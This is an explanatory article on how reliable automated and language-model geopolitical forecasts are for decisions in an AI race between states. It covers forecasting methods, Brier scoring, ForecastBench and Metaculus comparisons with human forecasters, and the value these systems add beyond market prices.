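# How reliable are automated geopolitical forecasts for decisions in an AI race between states?

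## What is an automated geopolitical forecast, and which AI race decisions could it inform?

An automated geopolitical forecast is a probability that software, rather than a person, assigns to a stated event in international politics, such as a war, a coup or a new trade ban. Political scientists have fitted statistical models of armed conflict for decades. More recently, researchers and companies have turned to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because one with a search tool can give a probability for almost any question within minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best of these systems are now about level with top human forecasters on one leading test.

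Governments act on forecasts even when they don't state them as numbers. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's research review for fp21, argues that every policy is a claim about the future. For example, a ban on selling AI chips to a rival assumes that the rival cannot soon make them at home. The AI competition between the United States and China rests on many such assumptions, and an automated forecaster could in principle estimate how likely some of them are to hold.

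An automated geopolitical forecast can only address a resolvable question, which is Scherer's term for one with observable criteria and a deadline. For example, it can address whether more than 100,000 people would die in the Russo-Ukrainian war in 2024, but not the open-ended question of what will happen in that war.

### The systems in use

The oldest kind of automated forecast comes from a statistical conflict model. To build one for civil war, in Scherer's example, an analyst lists factors that earlier research links to it (type of government, economic development, recent fighting), collects historical data on them for many countries, and finds the equation that best fits the data. The analyst then enters current values to get a prediction for the next period. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run a model of this sort. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it predicts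 deaths in armed conflict one to 36 months ahead and gives the probability that they will exceed certain thresholds. Its inputs include past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions (PRIO, 2025). This method needs many past cases, which exist for civil wars but not for AI races between great powers, since the present race is the first.

Language-model forecasters work mainly from text, so they can forecast one-off events for which nobody has a dataset. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial system for the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Language-model forecasters are not sharply distinct from statistical models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and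 Prediction* (2026) puts both on one scale, from equations with fixed parameters to agents that browse the open web.

In simulations, a language model plays a foreign leader or government. The CIA has a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes war games whose computer players include personas modelled on historical leaders, and *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) tests an "AI-powered adversary" in a NATO crisis game. A simulation produces a plausible move rather than a probability. An analyst can run the game a hundred times and count how often the simulated leader backs down, but the count measures how the software behaves, and the real leader may behave differently.

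### From question to probability

A trade ministry might ask an automated forecaster whether a rival state will restrict exports of a chipmaking metal before 30 June. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater that could take such a question. Other teams' systems work in much the same way.

The system first breaks the question into sub-questions, because searching on the question's own words finds too little. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in an early system. For an election, the direct search focused on polls, while sub-questions extended it to campaign finance, the economy and geopolitical events. For the metal, sub-questions might cover how the rival answered earlier trade restrictions, how much of the metal it sells abroad,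 and whether talks are scheduled.

The next step is to search the news. In the Bridgewater system, several copies of the model, known as agents, search independently, and each chooses its next query based on what it has found. Halawi and colleagues had weaker models and fixed the sequence of steps in advance. A model scored each article for relevance from its title and first 250 words, and a model then summarised the articles that passed. The forecast used the 15 most relevant summaries.

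The agent also needs a base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. If the rival has faced ten comparable restrictions and answered three with a metals ban, the base rate is 30%, and the forecast should move away from 30% only for a reason specific to this case. The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable. If only restrictions on chips count, there may be two cases, one of which led to a ban, and the base rate becomes 50%. Halawi and colleagues instructed the model to write arguments for and against the event, weigh them, choose an initial probability, and then check it for over- or underconfidence and compare it with base rates.

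*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes a run that shows how much the probability can change before the final forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025.

- The agent began at 50%, for want of any information.
- Its first search suggested that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time, and the estimate fell to 5%.
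- It then found that the US president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and the estimate jumped to 65%.
- Several more searches turned up nothing decisive.
- In its last step the agent took into account that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which people must redraw by hand, and it submitted 28%.

The name did not appear in time. Four other runs on the same question missed the point about fixed images, and the average of all five was 57%.

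That spread is why nearly everyone drafts several forecasts and combines them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, finds that 86% of the prize-winning bots in a late-2025 tournament did so. Developers still disagree about how best to combine them. Halawi and colleagues combined six forecasts using a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of extreme values. Alur and colleagues added a supervisor, another agent that reads the reasoning behind each forecast, looks for disagreements, and runs new searches to settle them, often for a base rate or a doubtful fact. Murphy tried a version of that idea and went back to averaging. Averaging reduces the effect of chance errors in a single run, but it can also dilute the one run that turned up the important information, as the WorldAtlas case shows.

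The last step corrects the calibration. Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that offers 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which converts the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts back. The constants come from past forecasts with known outcomes. With a multiplier of 2 and nothing added, 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 99%, and 50% stays the same. This makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse, so the correction helps only as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Constants fitted to forecasts about elections and share prices may not work for questions about a rival's secret laboratories.

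Many builders also limit the range of probabilities their systems can give. Murphy's agent cannot submit anything below 2% or above 98%, which reduces the damage from an overconfident mistake. But the agent must then give a one-in-ten-thousand danger the same 2% as a one-in-fifty danger.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

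Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In the invented example below, two forecasters answer the same four questions about a rival state, all with a deadline of 30 June. They favor the same outcome on each question, and both are wrong about the AI law.

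| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Overconfident forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts exports of a chipmaking metal | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Leaves a trade agreement | No | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Passes its AI law | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Tests a new long-range missile | No | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.21** | | **0.2275** |

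The overconfident forecaster did far better on three questions but lost that entire advantage on the fourth. If it had answered either 100% or 0% on every question, its score would have been exactly 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Both forecasters leaned the right way on three questions out of four. The cautious one claimed only 60% confidence and the overconfident one 95%, so neither was calibrated. A third forecaster with the same leanings, at 75% and 25%, would have scored 0.1875 and beaten both. (Four questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice.)

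The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. But the score barely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out a rare event, so a good average score is little evidence that someone can judge the risk of rare disasters. If a war has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who rules it out has an expected score only (0 − 0.01)², or 0.0001, worse than one who reports 1%, a difference too small to notice in a ranking of forecasters.

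### Misperception, the security dilemma and racing

Three terms from the study of international conflict describe what can go wrong between rivals. Suppose state A builds a large AI computing centre to find flaws in the software of its own power grid before hackers do. The same centre could find flaws in state B's grid. B cannot inspect it, so B builds one too, and A responds by building a second. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. It can happen without a mistake on either side. If B also wrongly believes that A is weeks away from an attack, B has a misperception, which is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that affects what a state does. If B skips safety tests to catch up, it is racing, which means giving up some safety or cooperation to develop AI faster and get or stay ahead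 of a rival.

Software can contribute to a misperception. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because US intelligence reported that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. The error concerned a present fact rather than a forecast, but a wrong forecast probability could pass up the same chain of command.

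### The decisions at issue

Five decisions come up often in discussions of an AI race. The table lists what a government would want to know about its rival before making each one.

| Decision | Rival's capabilities | Rival's intentions | Rival's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a crash programme | How close is it to the systems that matter, and with how much computing power? | Is it planning a crash programme of its own? | Would it speed up on learning of ours? |
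| Cut safety testing | Is its lag shorter than the time the tests take? | Would it release an untested system to be first? | Would it cut its own tests in turn? |
| Restrict chip exports | How soon could it make the chips itself? | Does it want them for weapons or for commerce? | Would it retaliate, smuggle, or build more factories? |
| Sabotage its project | How quickly could it rebuild? | Would it use the finished system to coerce others? | Could it identify the saboteur, and would it strike back? |
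| Accept a mutual limit | How far could it get by cheating before anyone noticed? | Does it mean to comply? | Would it match restraint or exploit it? |

Automated forecasters are best suited to the last column, because a reaction is usually something a government does in public by a certain date, so an analyst can write a resolvable question about it. The capabilities column mostly concerns hidden facts about the present. Software can assign probabilities to them, but nobody can score those forecasts while the answers stay secret, which may be for decades. An intention has no date on which it comes true, so analysts have to ask about actions that would reveal it, such as a budget line or a construction permit.

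Forecasting reactions poses a separate difficulty because it requires a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose a metals ban is 60% likely if the government restricts chips and 20% likely if it does not. Some of that 40-point gap may come from bad relations rather than the restriction, because governments tend to restrict chips when relations are already bad, and bad relations make a metals ban more likely anyway. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets, where people bet on events, cannot word a question to isolate the effect. A user can ask a machine forecaster for the effect directly, but no later event will show whether the answer was right.

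An automated forecast also depends on someone thinking of the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that yes-or-no questions cover only possibilities a person has already imagined, while the shocks that matter most are often ones nobody listed. They trained a model to give both an answer and a probability for open-ended questions, using some 52,000 drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model can therefore give answers nobody listed in advance, but an official still has to ask about the right subject.

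For reasons like these, SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a proposal for American intelligence, would treat model outputs as data points for an analyst to compare with others, not as finished intelligence. Alexander's own test shows why the analyst is needed. When asked for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, one commercial system gave 1% and another gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are campaigning for such a treaty, judged that the question lay outside what these systems are good at and remained hopeful. That looks like special pleading, as Alexander partly admits. But even if 2% were correct, it would only be the chance that the treaty comes about. For the decision in the mutual-limit row of the table, a negotiator needs the chance that the rival would keep to the treaty once both sides had signed.

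## How accurate are machine forecasters compared with the best people?

By late 2026 the best machine forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people on short-range tournament questions. Two separate testing programmes found evidence of this, using different questions, people and scoring. The headline results of both combine many subjects, so they are weak evidence about geopolitics alone.

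Claims that machines match the best human forecasters go back to 2024, but most of the early ones rested on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest, slightly better than the 0.111 of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. But backtests can leak information about the outcome to the model. A search tool restricted to old articles still returns some later ones, and the Bridgewater team found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A model may also remember an outcome from its training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. One experiment cited in the synthesis found a 52% gap in Brier scores between simulated and real ignorance. Live tests avoid both problems because nobody knows the outcomes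 when the forecasts are made.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the only such test that compares software with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) describe its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions, in two equal groups:

- Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in from public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period in late 2025 than its recent average.
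- Market questions come from four forecasting platforms. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025.

Each group counts for half of the final score. The leaderboard relevant here is the "tournament" one, where developers may enter systems that use any tools.

The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so the institute has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. It adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty, so it penalizes a bad forecast less on a hard question than on an easy one. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how well the market itself did. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect.

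The method compares forecasters across old and new questions through a chain of models that answered some of each. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model scored 0.14. On a different set in 2026, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.16. The superforecasters and the new model each beat the old model by 0.04, so the method rates them as equal, although they never answered the same question.

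That comparison depends on the old model being as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. Models tend to get worse at forecasting as their training data age. On one benchmark cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, performance on true-or-false questions fell 21.5% over four years. If age caused part of the old model's 0.20, the 2026 questions were easier than that score suggests, and an adjustment that ignored ageing would give newer models too much credit. The institute warns in general terms that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

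In October 2025 the superforecasters still had a clear lead, with an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for the best model then listed, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was already eight months old. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

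The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity between machines and superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, works much like Bridgewater's. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a human lead at least this large 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

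None of these p-values is close to the usual 0.05 threshold for calling a gap real, but that does not show there is no gap. A modest human lead over the xAI and DeepMind systems remains quite plausible, though there is little sign of one over Cassi's system.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no identified system had done before. In April the superforecasters still led on these questions by a wide margin. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives their Brier score as roughly 0.039, against 0.059 for the nearest machine.

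Some of the machines' high rankings are probably luck. In March 2026, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the models had fallen below them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among hundreds of entries, a few will look better than they are by luck, and the superforecasters had only one try.

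The institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for fall 2026. As of early December, no result from it appears to be public.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests in which machine forecasters, which it calls bots, answer the same questions at the same time as ten Pro Forecasters. Metaculus selects these people for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

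In the contest reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions between January and April, with 90 minutes to answer each. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. They could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Using separate questions kept Metaculus from picking bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

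The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

where *b* is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened, and *p* is the probability the Pro team gave to it. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%, the score is about −29. An average of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the Pros did better. (Numeric questions use a similar comparison.)

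| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, as implied by the p-value |

An average of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

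*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means two equal teams would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 93% of the time. The spring p-value of 0.247 is much lower partly because it is one-sided, and the two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. Neither season produced good evidence that the Pros were better. The summer gap of −0.26 does not prove a tie either, because its wide interval allows a lead of several points for either side.

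Almost all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. Newer models were part of the reason. All ten leading bot makers who answered a survey said they used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Better systems around the models seem to have helped too. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news and run one standard prompt several times. The best of them came second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th among 173 in spring 2026.

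A government that bought a single system should expect less accuracy than the team achieved. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. By summer, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Combining every available system does not help either, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

According to Metaculus, performance in the spring contest was also more uneven than the average shows. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly caught up because many of their wins were larger. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric ones. These samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Still, the Pros had a slight edge on yes-or-no questions, which is the form most questions about a rival government's next move take.

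Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places, according to standings reproduced in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

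A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. The contests between teams are better evidence of accuracy.

### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

The sharpest criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. It would lose customers if software were as accurate as its forecasters and far cheaper, but its objections are specific enough to check.

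Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that claims of "parity" compare improving software with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone, did little updating, and faced many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment notes that about eight of them answered each question. It assigns at least 16 forecasters to even a small client job, and they can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company also points to randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

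It also criticizes the questions. Developers now know the data sources and question templates and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen them before. Some "market" questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Some systems may simply repeat the market price (the probability implied by trading or crowd forecasts on a platform), a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

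The Metaculus contests remove much of the handicap. The Pros made fresh forecasts on the same questions as the bots, had three days for each, and could learn from one another. If stale forecasts and poor working conditions explained the machines' success, the Pros should have kept a clear lead. They had one through mid-2025, and Good Judgment cited that lead before the spring 2026 results came out. Those results and the summer ones undercut its argument. Good Judgment is right that ForecastBench can't establish parity by itself, but the Metaculus contests, which use current human forecasts, give nearly the same result.

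The Pros probably had help from AI, too. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%. The machine forecasters may therefore have matched AI-assisted professionals, and unaided professionals would presumably have done worse.

Part of the objection still holds. Metaculus scores a forecast when a question closes, so its contests don't test how well people or bots revise a forecast over months. The Pros are also a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters. Good Judgment says language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. Clients choose their own questions, and a foreign ministry's questions may be closer to theirs than to a tournament's.

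### Calibration

A forecaster can have a good average score and still be poorly calibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises the most direct evidence for machines, a Metaculus analysis of bots from the first half of 2025. Rescaling the bots' probabilities after the fact improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Rescaling would not have improved perfectly calibrated forecasts. The larger gain is about the same as a year's improvement on ForecastBench, although the two tests use different questions.

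Those bots are now well over a year old, and many builders have since added a rescaling step. But in August 2026, de Neufville still listed overconfidence among the flaws of forecasting agents. In a fall 2025 survey of bot makers, prize-winners who set a maximum and minimum for their bots' probabilities tended to score higher than those who did not (a correlation of 0.48).

Crowds of people have a much longer record than machine forecasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. No analysis of machine forecasters on that scale seems to exist.

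A system can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on one subject. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events and 20 of them happen, so its calibration looks perfect. If 80 of the events were economic and 12 of those happened, the rate for economic events was 15%. The other 20 were military moves, and eight of those happened, a rate of 40%. An official who used the system only for military warnings would see half the real risk.

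### Geopolitics and technology

Hardly anyone has published the breakdown by subject that would reveal such a problem in current systems. The spring contest covered 17 categories, including geopolitics, technology, AI and nuclear risks, but Metaculus only divided its results by type of question. If the 99 questions that the Pros answered were spread evenly, each category would have about six. Judging by how much the spring scores varied, six questions would leave a margin of error of 15 to 20 points either way, which is enough to hide the entire gap between bots and Pros in 2024. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 140 questions on geopolitics alone.

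Without scores, the remaining evidence is forecasters' opinions. Before the parity result, the institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many respondents also said AI does well on weather, sports and financial data but struggles with geopolitical judgment, where data are sparse. They were describing systems from early 2026 or before, which trailed clearly on market questions.

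de Neufville held a similar view a year earlier and has given it up. On this account, people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For a question about Ethiopia's election, Preseen's agent read results in Amharic from the electoral board's own documents. Few human forecasters could have done that.

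That is an advantage for following a foreign government, if the government publishes the documents. But it is a single example, and it comes from the company's own collaborator. The closest thing to a measurement is the July 2026 result on ForecastBench's market questions, which include wars and elections. Cassi's submission is recent, from May 2026. But the market questions also cover sports and commodity prices, so a high overall score could hide a weakness on wars.

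Technology is no better covered. The spring contest asked about Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Success on such questions shows that a bot can follow companies' announced plans and routine reports, but not that it can forecast how fast AI will advance.

### What the questions have in common

The spring 2026 Metaculus questions all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far mostly have the shortest horizons. Nobody yet knows whether current systems match superforecasters three or five years out, and getting direct evidence will take that long.

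The tests also select for questions with clear public answers. Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, and anyone could look up the answer that day (it was yes). Metaculus dropped 30 of the 327 questions it asked the bots because they turned out to be unclear or otherwise defective. A government still has to consider whether a rival has secretly decided to build a much larger AI programme, even though that question has no clear public answer.

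## How well do they do without a market price to start from?

On ForecastBench's market questions, a language model with no market price and no way to search the news does little better than always answering 50%. Systems that can search do much better, and a few tests suggest they can match a market whose prices they have not seen. But those tests cover public events, most of which people were already betting on, so they are a poor guide to forecasts about a rival's secret AI programme.

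### What the price is worth

On each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the source platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A model can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, where the maximum is 1. The superforecasters also saw prices in 2024, and one remarked that the market's 36% seemed about right. On half of the market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, so the answer is nearly certain from the price alone.

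Dominus reanalysed 423,396 resolved forecasts in August 2026 to see which forecasters had improved on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, which accounts for entries that beat the market by luck.

The test was slightly harder than Dominus' summary suggests. The summary compares forecasters with "the price they were handed", but ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084 (lower is better). Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

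Two forecasters are near exceptions. Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.017, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was already ahead on the same leaderboard. Still, Cassi can't have gained its lead by looking up newer prices, because the test already used the due-date price.

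ForecastBench publishes its scores as an index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A higher index score is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. The Brier scores below are equivalent to the index scores, after ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty.

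| Forecaster on market questions | Index score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the market price improved the baseline models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better by submitting that price unchanged. Excessive caution may be part of the reason. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models with market data in their prompts and found that they mostly followed the market but rarely matched it when the price was close to 0% or 100%. That hurts a model's score on a benchmark where half the prices are that extreme.

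The 51.5 does not show how Cassi's system would do without prices. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, ForecastBench's baseline models have no access to news and don't combine several forecasts, whereas the leading systems use news and combine forecasts. Outside developers' entries have no matching run without the price, so nobody can compare their results with and without it.

Models without search have also done poorly in other tests. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money, giving them only the wording of each question. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while a forecaster who gave every question the same base rate would have scored about 0.216. Only 34 of these later questions were about geopolitics, and the scores on them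 were erratic, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 at 0.229.

Out-of-date knowledge explains some of this weakness, but probably not all of it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of a group of models with prices on Manifold, another prediction platform, from the month when the newest model's training data ended. The models' Brier score was still twice the market's. (The older models in the group had less recent information than that, so the comparison somewhat favours the market.)

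### Systems that can search

Alur and colleagues tested how far a news search can replace the market price. They ran Bridgewater's system on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with and without the search and with and without the price. They blocked the main prediction-market sites so that the system could not look up prices itself.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Without the price | With the price |
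|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Copying the price would have scored 0.096, so search alone beat the price alone. Search also improved the system's forecasts more than twice as much as the price did. This was a backtest on a small set of questions, and backtests carry a risk of leaks. A live test in August 2025 avoided that risk. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system without access to prices again scored better than the market price, 0.100 against 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell which is better. Without prices or search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

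Blocking betting sites matters because a system with open web search may otherwise find a market price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Blocking the main betting sites would not remove every clue, since ordinary news stories also quote market odds.

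Actively traded markets are harder to match. Alur and colleagues also collected 1,610 questions from such markets on politics, economics and technology, including AI. These questions are closer to a government's concerns than ForecastBench's mix. The market scored 0.111 on them, better than their system's 0.126.

The Metaculus contests are the best evidence that leading bots don't need to copy good forecasters, since the bots came close to the professionals in 2026 without seeing their forecasts. The bots may have seen other crowd forecasts, though, because some of the questions also appeared on Metaculus' public site, and a bot with web search could have looked for betting odds on similar questions elsewhere.

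Automated systems do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no market price. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary ranking for these questions. But past data gives systems another good starting point on these questions. A system asked whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average can look up that average and how much the number of riots usually varies, whereas no such series exists for the size of a secret computing cluster.

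### What a model adds to a market

A forecast can be less accurate than a market and still improve on it, if the two make different mistakes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, set out the mathematics. Let *g* be the market price and *f* the model's forecast. The combined forecast is

*g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*)

where *λ* is the weight on the model. If the market gives a metals ban 40% and the model gives it 70%, a weight of 0.2 produces a combined forecast of 46%. The weight that gives the best Brier score is

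*λ* = E[(*f* − *g*)(*y* − *g*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

where *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and E is the average over many questions. The top line is positive if the market tended to be too low when the model was above it and too high when the model was below it. In that case some weight on the model helps, however poor the model is on its own.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four openly available models on 4,974 questions without giving them market prices or search. They compared the results with existing forecasts, which came mostly from markets and forecasting crowds and otherwise from statistical models. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts', but combining model forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing forecasts alone by 3.35%. Most of the benefit came on questions where few people had taken part. The models' total weight in the combined forecast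 averaged about 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the thinnest markets or smallest crowds, and 0.03 in the quarter with the busiest. On Polymarket the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A later test on 1,173 new questions found a gain of similar size, but its confidence interval included zero.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is more pessimistic. It covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and measures how much more probability a forecast gives to what actually happened once a model's view is added to the price. The answer is about 0.1% more, in relative terms, with no improvement from 2024 to 2026. The same measure gives the superforecasters about 9%. The human figure comes from one round, and on the 56 questions that both groups answered, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19%. Submissions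 with research tools added about 0.4%, but that gain disappears if one leaves out their best round. (Vaticinus builds forecasting systems of its own.)

The ability to search may determine whether a system can improve on the price in a busy market. Bridgewater's system trailed the market on these questions, but Alur and colleagues found that a mix of about one-third system and two-thirds market scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111. Tiwari's models, which could not search, added almost nothing in busy markets. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and questions, but a system would plausibly need to find news that traders had missed or misread to improve on their price.

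Specialised training can also help. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system trained to predict whether announced company mergers will go through. The system's forecasts beat the probabilities implied by market prices on deals outside its training data. Mergers suit this method because many past deals are available for training and much of the relevant information is public.

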